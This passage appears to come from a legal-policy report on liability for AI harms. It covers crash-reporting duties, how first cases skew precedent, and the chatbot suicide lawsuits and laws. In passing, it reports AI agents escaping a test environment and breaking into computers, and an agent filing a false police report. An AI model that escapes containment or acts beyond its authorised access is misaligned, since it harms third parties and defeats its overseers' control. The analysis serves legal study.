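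State attorneys general have more legal theories to choose from. Florida has combined product liability, negligence and consumer law, and California has already sued over an agent break-in. Some harms would still be hard for any of these officials to pursue. If a developer stops an agent just before it escapes from a test, there is no injured consumer and probably no personal data involved. Agencies also have no obvious case against a company that replaces its staff with AI lawfully, though they could have one if it discriminated in choosing whom to dismiss.

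### A duty to report crashes

US road safety regulators don't have to wait for complaints. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order names 106 manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Other companies, dealers and drivers have no duty to report.

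The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. For both kinds, a company must report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The table shows the current rules.

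| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
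| Smaller damage | Monthly report if the vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report |

The deadline for reporting a crash runs from when the company receives "notice" of it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice to include customer complaints, media reports and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified them. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

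These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a crash in which someone died, went to hospital or was struck while walking or cycling. They also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and to file a report every month even if they had nothing to report. The 2025 version added the $1,000 threshold and removed most duplicate reports of the same crash. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, it kept the basic structure but made some obligations significantly easier. A graph covering periods before and after the change can therefore show fewer reported crashes even if safety has not improved.

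### Why Tesla files most of the reports

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) counts the Level 2 crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine car makers reported fewer than ten each.

Tesla's cars send the company crash data automatically, and 83 percent of its reports came from that data. Ford also collected data from its cars, but it didn't show whether an airbag had deployed. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars and killed three people in all. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the safety board's investigators contacted the company.

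The board's percentages allow a rough correction. About 74 percent of all reports came from automatic data, and 95 percent of those were Tesla's. Leaving out all the automatic reports lowers Tesla's share from 85 percent to about 56 percent, so differences in data collection seem to explain a large part of the gap. The correction may go too far, because Tesla would have learned of some of the excluded crashes through complaints even if the cars had sent no data.

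Neither percentage shows whose system is safer, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Other car makers also sell Level 2 technology. The safety board cites a study of nine of them, in which 54 percent of 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that nobody should assume its crash data is statistically representative of all crashes.

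The bias also affects comparisons between the two technologies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, although Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars. One reason is that the order requires reports of minor damage only for automated driving systems, and those reports make up 2,615 of the 5,425. Another is that vehicles with automated driving systems usually have better sensors and send more data to the company.

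### What a reporting duty can't fix

The order covers many events that would never reach a court or a newspaper. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car and does $1,500 of damage, the company has to report it even if the car's owner accepts a payment and never complains. NHTSA says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations, and in April 2024 it opened one into Ford's hands-free system after learning of the two fatal crashes. But an agency that looks for problems in these reports will tend to look hardest at the companies that collect the most data.

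Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the definition of notice lets companies avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, even when they use other data from the same cars to develop their products. It wants the reporting duty to cover any company technically able to monitor its vehicles. NHTSA kept the definition in May 2026, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not just the car. But that wouldn't have helped in San Antonio, where the company heard nothing until someone posted on a forum. As a partial check, NHTSA compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints.

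Other gaps are deliberate. NHTSA rejected suggestions that companies report near misses, because of the extra work. It also rejected suggestions that they report total mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. Companies can also ask to keep parts of their crash descriptions confidential. These choices make sense for an agency that can demand more information once it opens an investigation, but they make the public data much less useful for estimating how often the technology fails.

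A reporting duty for AI agents would have the same weakness if the deadline began only when the developer discovered an incident, as it does under California's SB 53. For cars, the safety board has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 vehicles to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. The equivalent for AI agents would be a duty to keep logs of what they do and to check those logs for break-ins. Without such a duty, the developers that monitor their agents most closely could appear to have the most dangerous agents.

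## How the first cases can distort a general rule

The first case in which a court rules on harm by an AI agent will probably be unusual, because so few such harms reach court. The judge may have no other agent case to compare it with, yet the judge's reasoning will guide later disputes over shopping agents, coding agents and agents that run factories. Legal scholars disagree about how badly rules made this way fit the problem, and about whether later cases correct them.

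### From one case to a rule

Schauer thinks that bottom-up lawmaking by courts may produce worse law than writing rules without a case at hand. The argument has four steps:

1. A court that gives a reason for its decision makes a rule, since any reason covers more than one case.
2. To make a good rule, the court needs a fair idea of the whole range of future events that the rule will cover.
3. The judge sees one of these events in great detail, has to resolve it, and tends to take it as typical.
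4. That event is often untypical.

It follows that the rule will tend to suit the first case better than the later ones.

The first step depends on lawyers and judges taking earlier decisions seriously, and they do. Schauer checked the 222 briefs lawyers filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 and found that every one quoted an earlier decision of that court.

The third step is that people tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) gives the example of someone who has just learned of a death from a rattlesnake bite. That person will probably overestimate how many people rattlesnakes kill compared with bees. The death proves that rattlesnakes can kill, but it doesn't show whether most deaths from bites and stings are like it.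 A judge who assumes that future disputes will look like the one in the courtroom makes the same mistake.

Knowing about this bias may not prevent it. Schauer cites an experiment in which people's estimates moved towards a number even though researchers had told them not to use it. Judges also have to concentrate on deciding the case, and people who concentrate on a task often miss things in plain view. For example, pilots busy with their controls have failed to see other aircraft.

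Rachlinski describes an experiment closer to what a court does. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a libel claim over a post on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper and should get more protection. People who had read good things about the defendant's character were more inclined to find for the defendant, and they adjusted their view of the newspaper analogy to match. Early AI cases depend on similar analogies, such as whether a chatbot's answer is more like a product or speech. The experiment doesn't establish that trained judges would do the same, but it shows how sympathy for one person can influence a general rule.

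Litigants' choices help explain the fourth step. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen cases, accepts defeat in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the warnings were obvious and the smoker kept smoking even after falling ill. A lawyer for smokers would appeal the case with the most sympathetic client. Appeal judges would then see each side's best case and few ordinary ones. Choosing cases at random would not solve the problem, because a single case is too small a sample to describe a whole class.

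The main example in both works is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over an advertisement in which civil rights leaders criticised the treatment of demonstrators. The errors were small and Sullivan's reputation had probably suffered little, but an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court, which was highly protective of the civil rights movement, ruled that public officials can't win a libel suit unless they prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The same rule protects a newspaper that wrongly accuses a local official of financial misconduct, a more typical libel case. Schauer points out that no other country adopted the rule in the next forty years.

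In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an example from the law of evidence, the Supreme Court set out how judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert in that case had blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tyre. The Court had no serious data on how many experts in later cases would be as weak as this one.

Schauer uses these cases only to show that such distortion can happen, accepts that they may themselves be unrepresentative, and doesn't claim that the rule in *Sullivan* was wrong. A court can reach a good rule through an unusual case, so anyone who says that an early AI case made bad law has to show that the rule works badly, not just that the case was unusual.

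### Legislatures and notorious events

Statutes can be distorted in the same way as court rulings, according to Schauer and Zeckhauser, because legislatures often act after one notorious event. New Jersey passed Megan's Law, under which the authorities notify communities about sex offenders, after a man raped and murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. The Brady Law, a federal gun control statute, is named after James Brady, the press secretary severely injured by a bullet meant for President Reagan. Gun control, however, is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Legislators may realise that such a law is slightly misdirected and still vote for it, because the public is outraged and a law in the victim's name is an easy response.

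Schauer and Zeckhauser see the error as built into lawmaking by courts, because a court always has a particular dispute in front of it. A legislature can choose to start from a survey or statistics instead, so there the error is only a tendency, though a growing one.

Rachlinski gives a reason why legislatures can nevertheless do more damage. In the late 1970s, chemical waste began leaking into homes in Love Canal, a working-class neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with CERCLA, a law that made anyone who had deposited hazardous waste at a site, and any past or present owner of the land, pay for the cleanup even if they had been careful. This suited Love Canal, where many families lived on top of waste from a single company that could afford to pay. At many other sites, some of the companies were insolvent, so the few that remained had to pay for everything. The law's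 strict cleanup standards also applied to empty land. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste disposal sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked it first.

Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics, in which a formula fits every quirk of the old data and so predicts new data badly. Congress had good reason to act on abandoned waste, but it tailored its solution too closely to one place.

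Courts have less room to make this kind of mistake because they can award damages or order a party to do something, but they can't design a whole programme. Other courts will face the same issue with different facts, and lawyers and judges can later choose the most sensible answer. The parties may even be reversed, with a customer suing a lender in one court and a lender suing a customer in another.

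Courts are bad at comparing harms because judges usually see one case at a time. Rachlinski cites an experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues in which people who considered only an outrageous fraud awarded higher punitive damages than people who considered only a serious injury. People who saw both cases together awarded more for the injury. Legislators, by contrast, are used to weighing one problem against another because they spend much of their time on budgets.

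Rachlinski concludes that legislatures are best at long-standing problems they can study calmly, and that courts may be better at vivid disasters. For AI, that would mean leaving the first spectacular accident to the courts and asking legislatures to deal with slower harms, such as biased hiring software. The advice depends on several courts hearing several accidents, which is unlikely for harms that rarely reach court.

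### Do bad rules get weeded out?

In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest separately gave a reason to expect courts to correct their own mistakes. A bad rule costs people more than a good one, so the people it affects have more reason to go to court instead of settling. Courts therefore get more chances to replace bad rules than good ones, and the law improves even if judges aren't trying to improve it.

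An invented example shows how this works. Suppose there are only two possible rules, one good and one bad, and a judge tosses a coin to choose between them whenever somebody challenges the current one. If $c_B$ is the yearly chance of a challenge to the bad rule and $c_G$ is the yearly chance of a challenge to the good one, the good rule will in the long run be in force for this share of the time:

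$$\frac{c_B}{c_B + c_G}$$

If the bad rule has a 20 percent chance of a challenge each year and the good rule has a 5 percent chance, the good rule is in force 80 percent of the time. But if the bad rule has only a 2 percent chance of a challenge each year, the good rule is in force 29 percent of the time, and the bad rule lasts an average of 100 years each time a court adopts it.

A bad rule could attract few challenges. Schauer argues that once a court has made a rule, disputes with a clear answer under that rule tend to settle or never begin, even if that answer is wrong. Priest's own later work with Klein supports this, since it holds that close cases are the ones that go to trial. A mistake therefore takes longer to correct than to make, and the case that finally allows a correction may be as unrepresentative as the first.

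Gillian Hadfield, in *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992), adds that existing rules affect which disputes arise, so judges learn from a biased sample. Suppose a court decides that a chatbot company has been careful enough if it shows distressed users a helpline number. Companies add the number, and lawyers stop taking cases against those that have it. The court then hears only cases against companies without a number, so the number seems to be what matters, and judges never have to consider whether users call it.

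Good rules may also attract too many challenges. Schauer gives the example of a rule that produces the right result 99 percent of the time. If only the other 1 percent leads to litigation, judges see only the rule's failures and may replace it with something worse. Parties that face the same rule repeatedly also have a reason to keep fighting it if it hurts them, even when its application is clear. A rule that hurts AI companies could therefore attract more challenges than one that does equal harm to scattered users.

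Some early decisions are hard to undo because people have built so much on them, a problem social scientists call path dependence. Solow-Niederman gives the example of Section 230, which Congress wrote in response to two early court cases about online services. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a single appeals court interpreted the statute's main provisions, and courts still largely follow that interpretation. Companies have since built websites that rely on it, so a court considering a different reading today would have to take into account the effect on much of the internet.

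### What later judges can add

A judge who dislikes a precedent can sometimes distinguish the new case instead of overturning the precedent. This means leaving the old rule in place but holding that it doesn't apply when some further fact is present. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) uses a model of dog bites to examine whether distinguishing cases improves the law.

Their introductory example has only two breeds, pit bulls and golden retrievers. The best rule would always hold pit bull owners liable, but hold golden retriever owners liable only if the victim had not provoked the dog. The first case involves an unprovoked golden retriever, and a judge who dislikes dogs makes all owners liable for all bites. Later, someone kicks a golden retriever and it bites. A sensible judge would make an exception for provoked golden retrievers, but a judge who loves dogs would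 extend it to all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, which could be worse than having no exception.

In the full model, the dog's aggressiveness and the victim's quietness each have a score from 0 to 1, and every combination of scores is equally likely. The owner should be liable if the two scores add up to at least 1. The first judge considers only aggressiveness, and the second also considers quietness. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for four pairs of judges.

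| First judge | Second judge | Cases wrong under the first rule | Cases wrong after the second judge's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | Even-handed | 25% | 12.5% |
| Cares only about victims | Even-handed | 50% | 25% |
| Even-handed | Cares only about owners | 25% | 25%, all in owners' favour |
| Cares only about victims | Cares only about owners | 50% | 50%, all in owners' favour |

Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that distinguishing improves the law on average because it brings a relevant new fact into the rule. A moderate first judge also limits the damage that an extreme second judge will do. But the improvement depends on judges being able to change the law easily. If changing it takes a lot of extra work or exposes them to criticism, only judges who strongly dislike the current rule will do so, and their changes can make it worse. The law reaches the best possible rule only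 if every judge is unbiased, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and changing the law is easy. Overturning precedents outright doesn't improve the law on average, because it adds no new facts and the law may swing back and forth.

Gennaioli and Shleifer acknowledge that their model leaves out which disputes go to court and which settle. It also assumes that judges know how common each kind of dog bite is, which the judges in Schauer's account get wrong. The model's optimistic result is therefore most plausible where later cases bring in facts that the first one lacked and judges can learn about events outside the courtroom. Rubin and Priest's argument holds only if bad rules attract more challenges than good ones.

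These conditions vary widely within AI law. Copyright disputes over training data involve a lot of money and well-funded parties on both sides, and there are already many suits with different facts, so someone would probably soon challenge a bad early ruling. A bad ruling about agents that break into computers without causing a measurable loss could last much longer, because hardly anyone would have a claim worth bringing.

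### The first AI lawsuits as a sample

Solow-Niederman applies this debate to the fourteen early generative AI suits and sees both benefits and drawbacks in them. Lawsuits can draw attention to a problem and give legislators concrete facts. They can also force companies to disclose information, though not reliably. When OpenAI tried to move a defamation suit by Mark Walters to federal court, the judge ordered it to name every member of its limited liability company. OpenAI instead withdrew its request, and the case returned to state court.

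*Getty Images v. Stability AI* illustrates the danger of unrepresentative facts. Getty's complaint shows one of its football photographs next to a similar picture from Stability AI's image generator. In the generated picture, one player's leg bends unnaturally, the two players' arms merge, and there is a blurred Getty watermark. The picture's ugliness has no bearing on whether Stability AI infringed copyright, and the watermark matters mainly to a separate trademark claim. Solow-Niederman worries that such details could still influence a judge whose ruling would affect image generators that produce neither distorted bodies nor watermarks.

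Eleven of the fourteen suits were in one federal district, Northern California, where many technology companies have their headquarters. Rachlinski sees a safeguard in having several courts try different answers, and this concentration weakens it. Hadfield's point may apply as well. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the judge dismissed privacy claims in May 2023 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the private information at issue. Lawyers who read such rulings may bring copyright claims instead, leaving later judges with even fewer privacy cases to learn from.

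Solow-Niederman proposes narrower early rulings and a larger, more varied set of cases. Variety matters more than size, because judges would learn almost nothing about hiring software or agents from another hundred copyright suits. More varied litigation would require help for people whose injuries aren't worth a lawyer's time, and Solow-Niederman leaves open how to provide it without overloading the courts.

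Narrow rulings are easier to achieve. In early 2024, Solow-Niederman worried that a decision about Ross Intelligence's legal search tool might govern chatbots that work quite differently. The appeals court eventually ruled against Ross in a way that left later judges free to consider chatbots on their own facts, but this also left developers and authors with more years of uncertainty.

Schauer also recommends narrow early decisions and sees a case for having agencies write more of the rules after studying many events. If real disputes mislead judges as much as they inform them, that weakens one argument for strict standing requirements and one argument against advisory opinions, in which judges answer a legal question without a dispute between two parties. Federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, but in Massachusetts the governor or either branch of the legislature can ask the state's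 highest court for one. An advisory opinion about AI agents would not need an injured plaintiff, but the judges would have to imagine the facts, and imagined examples can mislead them too.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has the opposite worry, that unrepresentative suits will make developers too cautious. Schauer and Zeckhauser explain how this can happen without any change in the law. Restaurant owners heard about the large verdict against McDonald's over a hot coffee spill, but not about the suits that courts dismissed, the burns nobody sued over or the billions of cups that hurt no one. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler across America as a result, though they have no data. They consider excessive caution more serious when it stops a drug company from developing a medicine or a newspaper from investigating a story. Similarly, a developer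 alarmed by one verdict over medical advice might stop its chatbot from discussing medicines, even with people who have no doctor to ask.

A well-publicised win for the defendant could mislead developers in the other direction, so the theory doesn't predict whether they will be too cautious or too careless overall. The same company could be both, spending heavily to prevent the harms in the latest lawsuits and very little on harms that nobody has sued over, such as an agent entering another company's network.

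The facts of the first agent case could therefore matter for a long time. In California's suit against OpenAI, the break-in began when agents escaped from a test environment. A court that focused on that fact might require developers to isolate their tests better. That could be a sensible rule for tests, but it would be little help to a judge in a case where a customer had set an agent to work on a supplier's computers.

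## Following the chatbot death cases into case law and statute

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the kind of case that Schauer and Zeckhauser warn about. It involved a terrible loss and a sympathetic plaintiff, and the judge had almost no other chatbot cases to compare it with. Many similar lawsuits, a Senate hearing and new state laws followed, so we can check how much of the later law came from this case and whether any of that law fits autonomous agents.

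### Garcia's case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and Setzer mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives his mother Megan Garcia's account of what happened next. He became dependent on the app, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024.

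If his parents had accepted the therapist's explanation, the death might never have become an AI case. Instead, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in October 2024. The founders had developed similar chatbots at Google before they left, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to a copy of the complaint from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024), one of the two groups representing her.

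### What the judge decided

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway allowed most of the claims to continue but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Strict liability for defects, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. The companies argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. She ruled that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not as far as they concerned the ideas the characters expressed.

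The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the companies could rely on their users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She drew on an earlier case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model determines what to remove from a website.

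On negligence, Conway found that the companies owed a duty of care. Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others to take precautions if they can control that risk, and Garcia had alleged that the companies knew the dangers when they released the app. Conway rejected the narrower idea that they had taken charge of Setzer the way a hospital takes charge of a patient. She also kept Google in the case, as a possible maker of a component and for allegedly helping Character Technologies distribute a product it knew was defective.

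The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that Conway's dividing line doesn't hold because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. His objection to the dividing line is harder to answer, because a character's habit of insisting that it is human, for example, is both a design choice and something the character says.

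An appeals court could have settled these questions. But a defendant usually can't appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free speech organisation FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In June 2025, FIRE offered the court a brief supporting an early appeal (*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal*, 2025). No appeals court had ruled by January 2026, when the parties agreed to settle. Conway dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the companies had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

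The ruling therefore has little formal authority. It doesn't bind any other judge, and nobody tested Garcia's evidence at trial. Conway never had to decide whether the app caused Setzer's death.

### The lawsuits that followed

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependence, contributed to his self-harm, and lacked adequate safeguards. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that *Raine v. OpenAI* also treats the chatbot as a defective product.

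K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that lawyers increasingly focus these complaints on safeguards, default settings and marketing instead of individual answers. That focus keeps the complaints on the side of Conway's line where product liability applies. The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, helped to bring Garcia's case and had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before adding four more in October 2026. Lawyers who bring repeated cases can reuse what worked in one case in the next, even when the first ruling isn't binding.

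A judge ordered Raine's case and a dozen others to be coordinated at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), so one court in San Francisco handles the preparation for trial in all of them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes the Enneking family's suit, which Florida's attorney general later highlighted. The cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 a new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

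Many more state governments sued that autumn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Including Florida, which had sued in June, nine state governments were now suing OpenAI. The eight October state suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children.

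Other suits concern violence against people who never used the chatbot. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free speech defence, which the widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). This case could matter more than Garcia's for autonomous agents, because the victim was not a user of the product.

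### From the lawsuits to legislation

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is AI. The operator must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer at-risk users to a crisis service.

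When an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The operator must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material for these users. The law doesn't require operators to check anyone's age. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

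The order of events helps to show which parts of the litigation could have influenced lawmakers.

| Date | Lawsuits | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A federal judge allows product claims over social media features | |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act takes effect, with a future duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | The EU adopts a directive treating software as a product |
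| January 2025 | | Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| May 2025 | Conway's ruling | New York enacts a law on AI companions |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | |
| September 2025 | Three parents who had sued testify in the US Senate | Senators introduce the AI LEAD Act |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243; senators introduce the GUARD Act |
| January 2026 | Garcia's case settles | |

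Padilla introduced SB 243 after Garcia's complaint had drawn publicity but almost four months before Conway's ruling, so the ruling could not have prompted the bill. Padilla cited the death of Garcia's son when promoting it, and Garcia campaigned for it. A lawsuit can therefore influence a statute before a judge decides anything, which means lawmakers may rely on untested allegations.

The Senate hearing shows the connection more directly. Garcia (2025) attached court documents to her written testimony, including her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it. Another mother, who had sued Character.AI anonymously over harm to her son, came forward publicly for the first time in her testimony (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Raine's father also testified. Thirteen days later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, both members of the subcommittee that held the hearing, introduced the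 AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors.

The lawsuits helped put companion chatbots on the agenda, but they didn't determine what the final law would require. Legislators removed parts of SB 243, such as a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

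### Would the laws have come anyway?

Some of these rules would probably have passed without the deaths. In 2018, California restricted bots that hide their identity to sell things or influence votes, and EU lawmakers had agreed on a broader disclosure duty before Garcia sued. Concern about children and companion chatbots also predated the lawsuit, as Italy's data protection authority had acted against Replika in February 2023.

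The clearest alternative cause is social media. By 2024 thousands of people were suing platforms over harm to young users. The ban on unpredictable rewards in the original SB 243 resembled proposals aimed at those platforms. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI are similar to the ones they had just settled with Meta.

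The same applies to the case law. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, legal scholar Renee Henson treats Conway's ruling as part of a wider change in which courts have begun to let claims over harmful algorithms proceed. One of Henson's main examples is *Anderson v. TikTok*, an appeals court decision about a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous online challenge. The court issued it in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

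The lawsuits seem to have had more influence on the content and timing of companion chatbot laws. Disclosure rules existed before the lawsuits, but suicide protocols for chatbots were new in US state law in 2025, and both New York and California adopted them within a year of Garcia's complaint. But chatbots were spreading quickly, and other deaths might have had the same effect, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that these cases made lawmakers act sooner and focus on self-harm.

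### Which rules would cover an agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent gets into a supplier's computers without permission. In one version, it disables a safety system and a worker is injured. In the other, nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed, but the supplier spends $200,000 investigating the intrusion. The table shows whether the rules from the chatbot cases and laws would help the victim recover damages in each version.

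| Rule | Injured worker | Supplier with investigation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a product | Yes, if the developer sold or distributed the agent | Usually not enough |
| Design defect | Yes | Usually not enough |
| Duty based on foreseeable risk | Probably | Rarely |
| Duty to warn | Possibly, if a warning would have changed what the customer did | Rarely |
| Age checks | No | No |
| Crisis protocols | No | No |
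| Disclosure that the user is talking to a machine | No | No |

**Software as a product.** Conway's reasoning may suit agents even better than chatbots. If an agent disabled a safety system, the free speech defence would be weak because that act is not an idea or an expression. People injured by a product they weren't using can also sue under product liability. Conway relied partly on a Florida court's decision to treat Lyft's app as a product after a driver allegedly distracted by it hit the plaintiff. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this protection to the early twentieth century, when courts let people sue a car's manufacturer without having a contract with it, which allowed pedestrians to sue as well as drivers.

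The supplier has a harder case because product liability, like negligence, rarely covers purely financial loss. The EU directive treats software as a product and covers some destruction of data, but it compensates only individuals, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes. A product liability claim may also fail if the agent escaped from an internal test and was never on the market.

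**Design defect.** Sharkey describes two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under one, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other, the risk-utility test, compares the design's risks with its benefits. The choice of test matters for agents because a risky design may harm people other than those it benefits.

Suppose a million customers use the agent (all figures here are invented). Requiring their approval before it changes anything on another company's system would cost each customer $3 a year in lost time, or $3 million altogether. It would reduce the expected damage to outsiders' property from $10 million a year to $4 million. Under the risk-utility test, the design without approvals looks defective, because a $3 million precaution would prevent $6 million of damage. Customers might still prefer that design, since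 it saves them time and strangers bear most of the damage. A test based only on customers' expectations could therefore miss the defect.

**Foreseeability.** Garcia relied on internal warnings at Google to argue that the danger was foreseeable. The injured worker could use developers' own reports of agents escaping their limits in the same way. The worker may also have a stronger case than the plaintiffs in the Florida State University case, where OpenAI can point to a gunman who chose to kill. When an agent acts without instructions, no person has chosen to do harm. California's AB 316 also bars defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that their system didn't cause it.

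Courts don't always grant a remedy for foreseeable harm. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effects on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A supplier suing over its own break-in has a more direct loss than the school districts did. Customers who lost money because its deliveries were late would have a much weaker claim.

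**Duty to warn.** Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. The supplier didn't choose the agent and wouldn't see a warning on it, so any warning would have to go to the customer. Sharkey argues that the duty to warn continues after a sale if the manufacturer learns of a substantial risk. A developer that discovered its agents were breaking into other systems might have to tell every customer to restrict them, and could be liable to the injured worker if it didn't.

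Sharkey thinks the duty could also cover risks that another company adds to a developer's model. Conway's ruling on Google raises a similar possibility. A duty that broad would help when an agent combines one company's model with another's software, but Goldman fears developers would respond by refusing to let others build on their models.

Age checks, crisis protocols and disclosure rules protect the person using the chatbot. Neither an age check on the employee who started the agent nor a referral to a crisis line would have protected the worker. SB 243 also excludes bots that companies use only for business operations. Its disclosure rule would not prevent the break-in, since breaking into the supplier's computers doesn't depend on convincing anyone that the agent is a person.

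Requiring AI agents to identify themselves to the people they message could help with other agent harms. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued five AI companies. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Officers could have treated the report more cautiously if it had included a notice that a machine wrote it. Requiring such a notice would take a different law, because SB 243 protects users of companion chatbots and not people who receive messages from an agent.

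### A foundation or a distraction

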